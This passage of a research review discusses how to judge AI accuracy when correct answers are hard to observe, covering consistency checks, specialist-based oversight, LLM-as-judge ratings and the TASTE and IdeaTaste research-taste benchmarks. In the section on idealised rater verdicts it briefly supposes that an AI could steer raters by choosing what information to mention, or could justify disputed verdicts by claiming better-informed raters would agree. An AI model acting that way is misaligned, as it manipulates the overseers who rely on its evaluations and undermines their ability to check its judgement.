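The legal tests concerned decisions whose correctness often can't be observed. If a suspect stays in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended on release. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo 1,560 criminal records and altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail for the original record but granted it for a worse one. They also tested a smaller model that predicted human rights violations. When it had predicted no violation, rewording the fact that had influenced it most reversed its prediction in half of the cases.

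Each contradiction shows that an AI has made at least one error, however inaccurate the people running the test are. Suppose an AI judges 100 claims and their 100 opposites, and contradicts itself on 10 pairs. At least 10 of its 200 answers are wrong. But the answers in the other 90 pairs could all be right or all be wrong. An AI that denies the link between vitamin D deficiency and fractures however the question is worded passes the test even though it is wrong.

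The people running the test must also get the rule right. If a rewording changes a question's meaning, for example, two different answers may both be correct.

### Newer consistency tests

Recent models still contradict themselves. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and four reworded versions of each, some of which reversed the correct answer. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. With equal accuracy on every version and independent errors, it would have done so for about 95%. Most of the failures came from rewordings that added or moved negations. With more reasoning, the model got all five versions right for 85.4% of the questions.

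Matching answers don't show that a model is right. With more reasoning, the larger GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times on 250 questions about "all" and "some", and was wrong every time. That answer stays the same when a question is negated, so a model that always gave it would never contradict itself. Gu and Chen detected the errors because they knew the correct answers.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on probabilities that depend on an unknown fact, such as whether a news source is careful. Suppose a model assigns a 70% chance that the source is careful, a 90% chance that a claim is true if the source is careful, and a 50% chance that it is true if the source is careless. These answers imply that the claim has a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% chance of being true. If the model gives 65% when asked about the claim directly, at least one of its answers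 is wrong.

For the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5, the direct and implied probabilities differed by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. For every model, errors tended to be larger where the differences were larger, partly because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A large difference can therefore help show which answers to distrust. But even when the two probabilities nearly matched, the models' direct answers had average errors equivalent to about 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

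Forecasters can also be compared by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score reached 0.92 for a rule about conditional probabilities, but it varied greatly with the rule and the questions. For a rule about an event and its opposite, it was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on another.

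This correlation doesn't mean that removing contradictions makes forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to fit certain rules, which made them more consistent on those rules but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules. They also note that a forecaster who always answers 50% will pass several of the checks, including the one on an event and its opposite.

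*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of correcting inconsistent forecasts from a system based on GPT-5.1. Two methods removed every measured contradiction. Moving the forecasts to a set that obeyed the consistency rules improved the Brier score by 2.79%, while asking a language model to reconcile them made the score 3.98% worse.

For their own method, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on the forecasts, the reasoning behind them and the outcomes of past events. This improved the score by 9.3% but left some contradictions. Without the reasoning, the gain was only 2.67%. The training rewarded accuracy as well as consistency, so it still depended on results.

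### Experts who can only rule answers out

When a question spans several fields, no one person may know the answer, but a specialist may know that the answer lies outside their own field. For example, a heart specialist might be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such judgments.

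Each question has K possible answers, and each answer falls within one specialist's field. The researchers pick an answer at random and ask the specialist in that field whether it is correct. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have an ordinary correct label. If the specialist says no, the researchers know one wrong answer and check whether the AI chose it.

Let A be the AI's accuracy. On the share 1 − A of questions that it gets wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong answers. The specialists are equally likely to have ruled out any of these, so the ruled-out answer is the AI's choice one time in K − 1. If r is the rate at which the AI chose the ruled-out answer, then r = (1 − A)/(K − 1), and therefore

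A = 1 − (K − 1)r

If the AI chooses the ruled-out answer on 5% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%.

A ruled-out answer carries less information than a correct label. To estimate an AI's accuracy with the same variance, researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/A ruled-out answers for each correct label, where K is the number of options and A is the AI's accuracy. This is about 3.4 with four options and an AI that is 85% accurate, and 71 with 16 options and an AI that is 20% accurate.

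Yin and colleagues tried the method on standard tests with small OpenAI models. The table compares accuracy on the full answer key with two estimates, averaged over three runs. The first estimate used only ruled-out answers, in numbers chosen to match the variance of the ordinary labels. The second combined an estimate from ruled-out answers with one from ordinary labels, giving more weight to the one with less variance.

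| Test | Full answer key | Ruled-out answers only | Both kinds of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (specialised knowledge) | 78.0% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 59.5% | 63.7% | 65.1% |
| MATH | 44.2% | 41.1% | 44.9% |
| MATH, with step-by-step reasoning | 83.9% | 81.4% | 83.9% |

The method did worse on a task with many options, sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. On the original set of 496 reports, ordinary labels gave an estimated accuracy of 19.4% and ruled-out answers gave 10.8%. The estimate from ruled-out answers had a standard deviation of about 16 points, which made it nearly useless. Yin and colleagues also used ruled-out answers to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining AI models. On three tests, the resulting systems were more accurate than ones designed by people.

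No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues produced the ruled-out answers from answer keys, so the experiments test the formula but not whether specialists can supply reliable answers.

The method requires choosing the specialist at random. Suppose an AI gets 15% of four-option questions wrong, always by choosing the most tempting wrong answer. With a random specialist, the AI's answer is the one ruled out in a third of these errors, which gives the correct accuracy estimate of 85%. If the specialists could choose which answer to rule out, they might always pick the most obviously wrong one. The AI would never have chosen that answer, so its estimated accuracy would be 100%.

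The specialists must also be right about their own fields. Suppose they wrongly reject the correct answer 5% of the time but make no other mistakes. Out of 400 four-option questions, about 100 go to the specialist whose answer is correct, and the specialists wrongly reject five of those answers. An AI that is always right would therefore choose the rejected answer on five of the 305 questions with a rejected answer, so its estimated accuracy would be about 95%.

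The method is therefore most useful for questions that are hard because they span many fields. If an AI judges better than the specialists even in their own fields, the specialists' mistakes again limit the score it can get, even if it is always right.

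## Disagreements about standards: the case of research proposals

An AI and a rater can know the same facts about two research proposals and still disagree about which is better, because they give different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Better knowledge corrects factual mistakes but doesn't settle which weights to use. Disagreements over facts and over weights both occur in TASTE, a test built on the preferences of AI safety researchers. The best AI model in the original study agreed with the researchers on only 60% of pairs, and there is little evidence that it was the better judge.

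### Facts and weights

Suppose raters score proposals from 0 to 10 for importance and for feasibility. Proposal A gets 8 and 3, and proposal B gets 5 and 7. A rater who gives importance a weight of w and feasibility a weight of 1 − w arrives at these totals:

A: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w

B: 5w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 2w

A scores higher than B if w is above about 0.57. A rater who sets w at 0.7 therefore prefers A, and one who sets it at 0.4 prefers B, without either making a mistake.

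Suppose both raters overlooked an earlier study showing that A is much easier than it looks and deserves a 6 for feasibility. A's total becomes 6 + 2w, so A scores higher than B whenever w is above 0.25. The rater with a weight of 0.4 was wrong by their own standard, and an AI that knew about the study could correct them. But someone with a weight of 0.2 would still prefer B, however much they learned about the two proposals.

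"More accurate than the raters" therefore has a clear meaning only once someone has fixed the weights. The more accurate judge is then whichever more often reaches the verdict that follows from those weights and the facts. An AI could know more than the raters about every proposal and still judge them worse, because it applied weights nobody asked for.

The agreement rate does not distinguish between the two kinds of disagreement. If an AI and a rater never made a factual mistake but their weights led to different verdicts on 30% of pairs, they would agree on 70%, and neither could raise that figure by learning more. Someone who assumed that the two were equally accurate and made independent errors would estimate from the 70% that each was right 82% of the time.

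### What raters would conclude with more information

Under one proposal, a judgment is correct if the raters would reach it given all the relevant information and enough time to think. Ideal observer theories in moral philosophy define right and wrong in a similar way. This standard is attractive because it corrects the raters' factual mistakes without changing their weights. In the example, the rater with a weight of 0.4 would switch to A, and the one with a weight of 0.2 would stay with B.

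One objection is that nobody can observe this verdict. Researchers can give raters more time or more to read, but never everything relevant. If the AI under test supplies the information, it can influence the raters by choosing what to mention. And an AI could defend any disputed verdict by claiming that the raters would agree if they knew more.

There may also be more than one ideal verdict. Raters who start with different weights may keep them however long they reflect. Even a single rater's conclusion might depend on whether they heard the case for A or the case for B first. Researchers would then have to choose a procedure, and their choice would partly determine the verdict.

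Researchers could test a weaker version. They could specify a procedure, such as reading three related papers and discussing the proposals for an hour, and ask the AI to predict the raters' verdicts at the end of it. The raters would then follow the procedure for a random sample of pairs. If they usually moved towards the verdicts the AI predicted, without having seen them, that would be evidence that the AI had detected something they had missed.

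### Items with several acceptable ratings

Even a single careful rater sometimes finds more than one answer acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of asking for a rating. With forced choice, a rater picks one option, such as "toxic" or "not toxic" for an online comment. With response sets, the rater marks every option that seems reasonable, possibly both.

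They describe the relationship between the two with an equation for each item:

O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* gives the share of raters who would choose each response set if they answered carefully, E describes their careless errors, F describes how they pick one option from their set, and O is the resulting distribution of forced choices.

Suppose 30% of raters accept only "toxic", 30% accept only "not toxic" and 40% accept both, and nobody makes a mistake. If three quarters of the last group choose "not toxic" when forced to pick one, 60% of all raters choose "not toxic" and 40% choose "toxic". The majority label is "not toxic", although 70% of raters find each answer acceptable. The split would also be 60–40 if 60% of raters accepted only "not toxic" and 40% only "toxic", so forced choices can't distinguish real disagreement from shared uncertainty.

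This can rank the wrong AI judge first. Suppose 80 of 100 comments are clear and the other 20 could reasonably go either way. When forced to choose, most raters label those 20 "not toxic".

| | Clear comments judged correctly | Answer on the other 20 | Match with forced labels | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80 of 80 | "toxic" | 80% | 100% |
| Judge B | 72 of 80 | "not toxic" | 92% | 92% |

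Judge A never gives an unreasonable answer, but judge B scores 12 points higher against the forced labels because it resolves uncertainty the way the raters do.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the problem with five commercial language models that rated the toxicity of another system's output. The judge selected by the usual methods performed 34% worse than the judge selected by a method that allowed for several acceptable ratings. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by collecting response sets, or by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

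Guerdan and colleagues' θ* is a modest form of idealised judgement, made up of the options that raters would consistently endorse when working carefully. It therefore excludes careless mistakes but not mistakes caused by false beliefs. For example, a careful rater who had never heard of the earlier study would still mark proposal A as hard. Guerdan and colleagues also accept that raters may differ in the options they endorse, so they don't look for a single ideal verdict.

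### How TASTE turned preferences into labels

Few people could say for certain which of two AI safety proposals would prove more useful. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore uses the preferences of experienced researchers as the reference. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four people assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes to read and score each proposal and another four to discuss it.

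The researchers were told to give preferences that "an experienced AI alignment researcher in that domain would agree with", a standard that itself relies on a better-informed judge. At first, when two researchers who were not discussion partners ranked the same two proposals, they chose the same one 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Baig and colleagues raised this figure by selecting which judgements to keep:

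- They kept only judgements that a researcher still held with "strong" confidence after the discussion. Agreement with people outside the discussion was 68% for these.
- They required a gap of at least two points between the two scores, which raised agreement to 83% for proposals on the same question and 79% for proposals on different questions.
- They limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the 166 that remained.

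This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

Discussion did not bring the researchers as a group closer together. Across all levels of confidence, agreement between people who had not talked to each other was 53% before the discussions and 49% after. It rose only among the strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, based on just 76 and 65 comparisons. The discussions may have helped people recognise which of their opinions others would share. They are only weak evidence that more reflection leads everyone to the same verdict, though a few minutes per proposal is far from ideal conditions.

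### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model, Fable 5, to summarise 129 disagreements and sort them by main cause. The last column adds what it would take to resolve each kind.

| Main cause | Share | Would more information resolve it? |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Yes, after a second reading |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Yes, with a clearer text |
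| One did not know about earlier work | 9% | Yes, after reading it |
| Different expectations about results, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% | Often, but someone may have to run the study |
| Different weighing of importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | Not necessarily |
| Unclear how well the proposal answered its question | 5% | Partly, with clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | Unknown |

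About a third of the disagreements therefore came from misreading, unclear text or missing knowledge. A well-read AI could do better than the raters on these. It might also do better at predicting results, although nobody could confirm that from the proposal alone. Greater knowledge would give it no special authority on the 21% that came from weighing considerations differently.

In one case, a researcher ranked a proposal first because it was a simple and necessary first step, and another disliked it because it was not novel. After talking, they understood each other's reasons but still disagreed, so they seem to weigh these qualities differently. Other cases are harder to sort, and an AI sorted the cases using its own summaries, so the percentages are approximate.

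### Could the models be the better judges?

The 19 models in the original study matched the researchers' labels on 41% to 60% of pairs, with Fable 5 scoring highest. Random guessing would average 50%, and with 92 pairs it would usually score between 40% and 60%. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. A model that scored far below 50% would be systematically preferring what the researchers rejected, which could reflect a different standard as easily as poor judgement.

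Fable 5 disagreed with the researchers too often to be the better judge, if the researchers are equally accurate and make independent errors. Under those assumptions, their 77% agreement with each other implies that each is right on about 87% of pairs, since 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. A perfect judge would therefore disagree with about 13% of the labels. Fable 5 disagreed with 40%, so it must have been wrong on at least 27% of pairs, about twice the researchers' error rate.

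The argument for the models can still hold if the researchers often make the same errors. Fable 5 is the better judge only if it is right in more than half of its disagreements with the labels, which would require more than 20% of the labels to be wrong. Researchers with a 20% error rate would agree 77% of the time only if they were wrong together on 8.5% of pairs, about double the 4% expected from independent errors. For Fable 5 to be right on 95% of pairs, at least 35% of the labels would have to be wrong, and the researchers would have to be wrong together on at least 23.5% of pairs.

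Another result is evidence against this. On 63 of the pairs, the researchers outside the discussion mostly supported the label. If errors were independent, only one or two of these labels would be wrong, and a perfect judge would match nearly all of them. Fable 5 matched 64%. On the 16 pairs where the outside researchers mostly opposed the label, it matched 56%. A model that was right on about 64% of pairs, with errors independent of the researchers' errors, would match about 63% of the first group and 50% of the second, close to Fable 5's results. For Fable 5 to be right in all its disagreements on the first group, both sets of researchers would have to be wrong on about 23 pairs.

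In the main test, each model had to set its own taste aside and predict a particular researcher's choice, so a wrong prediction can't show that the model judges better than that researcher. In a second version, the models read the same instructions as the researchers and gave their own preferences. Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, Fable 5's stayed at 60%, and no model scored above 62%. Even at 62%, the same calculation implies errors on at least 25% of pairs.

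### Signs of a different standard

Some of the mismatch comes from different standards. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. They compared the answers with the models' predictions of the researchers' choices and with the labels.

| Correlation of the models' ratings with | Their own predictions | The researchers' labels |
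|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Feasibility | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models could identify the novel proposals, which the researchers tended to choose, but the models gave novelty almost no weight. They relied mainly on their own ratings of importance, which barely matched the researchers' choices. The figures for importance are harder to interpret, because a model could be wrong about which project matters more or could be applying a different definition of importance.

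The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, which everyone was instructed to ignore. Fable 5 matched only 31% of the labels when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 69% when they answered different questions. Hiding the question raised its agreement on the 18 same-question pairs to 47%, and raised the average of five models by 17 percentage points.

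The instructions, which the models were also given, told raters to ignore fit with the question and to penalise proposals that merely repeated well-known work. A judge that departs from either rule has made an error by the standard set for the task, even if its ratings fit some other standard. This would not follow if the instructions had left raters to decide how much weight to give each consideration.

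### How far the TASTE figures can be trusted

The 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals, so one unusual opinion about a proposal that appears often can affect ten pairs. One researcher supplied 38 of the labels and another 27. A model's score therefore depends heavily on how well the model matches the taste of these two people, although others checked their labels.

Baig and colleagues also had to simulate many of the human comparisons, because often no single outside researcher had scored both proposals. They took a score for each proposal from people outside the discussion and treated the proposal with the higher score as the preferred one. They left out ties, which reduced the comparison to 85 pairs. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. When they varied which pairs they removed to enforce the ten-pair limit, agreement ranged from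 70% to 82%.

At 83% agreement, a perfect judge would score about 91%, and a model that scores 60% would be wrong on at least 31% of pairs. The labels come only from strongly confident researchers, so they are probably more accurate than the scores used to check them. If so, a perfect judge would score above 91%.

The comparison is much closer without the four most frequent proposals. On the remaining 52 pairs, the researchers agreed 70% of the time, which implies that each was right on about 82%. Fable 5 scored 62%, so it would be wrong on at least 20% of pairs, against 18% for the researchers, a difference that means little with so few pairs. Fable 5 could still be much worse than the researchers, but the 20% minimum is no longer enough to show it.

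The 77% also depends on how the pairs were selected, since it covers only those that at least one researcher found clear after discussing them. On the full set of proposals, the researchers initially agreed little more than half the time, so there was hardly any human standard for a model to match or surpass.

### Designing experiments and choosing problems

TasteVal measures a different skill, because it supplies the research problem and scores only how well a model designs and interprets experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn found that leading models' compute multiplier on this skill has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

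A model that is good at designing and interpreting experiments could help settle some of the disputes in TASTE, because 23% of the researchers' disagreements came from questions like whether a technique generalises. But the model would have to run the experiments, and judges in TASTE see only a short text. A high multiplier also can't show how much weight a safety programme should give to novelty, or which problem it should study first.

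There are similar signs of a gap between the two skills in political science. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

### Comparing proposals with later papers

Researchers can also compare an AI's proposals with what people go on to study, without asking anyone for a preference. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models the literature on four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. It then measured how closely these matched papers from 2026. One language model broke each abstract into five parts, including the problem, the approach and the research plan. Another checked which parts of each paper also appeared in similar proposals. The results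 were compared with how well the 2026 papers matched one another.

The models reached about 26% of the human level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. Their proposals matched the problems and motivations in published papers far more often than the approaches. For example, one paper reduced a network's data transfers by retraining the part that decides which components to use. A model proposed leaving the network unchanged and loading in advance the components it was likely to need. These count as different approaches, but that doesn't show which would work better.

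A research community's publications depend on funding, fashion and available equipment as well as merit, so a model with better judgement than the community might match them less. To check for this, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers rate 96 of the proposals and 96 of the papers without knowing which were which. The table compares these ratings with the share of published ideas that each model's agents matched when they could see one another's earlier proposals, averaged over the four areas.

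| | Published ideas matched | Reviewers' overall rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 46.9 |
| Human papers | 12.3% | 49.5 |

Among the models, the ranking by agreement is almost the reverse of the ranking by quality, possibly because vague proposals are easier to match. Reviewers saw only 16 proposals from each model, so the order of the middle four in quality could easily change, but Llama 4 Scout is far below the rest. Reviewers rated DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which matched the fewest ideas, above the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution.

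Zhong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the proposals with no published counterpart were mostly weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. Reviewers gave these proposals an average of 46.6 for expected success, compared with 54.2 for proposals that had a counterpart and 70.7 for the human papers. But the two groups of proposals differed by only about one point in overall rating. Reviewers also suspected an AI author in 86% of their reviews of proposals and 39% of their reviews of papers, so prejudice against AI writing could have lowered the proposals' scores.

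Expected success is still a human forecast. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated ideas had an advantage in expert ratings at first, but the advantage narrowed once people carried the ideas out. Carrying out a random sample of matched and unmatched proposals would show which ones work, though people would still have to decide how much each successful result was worth.
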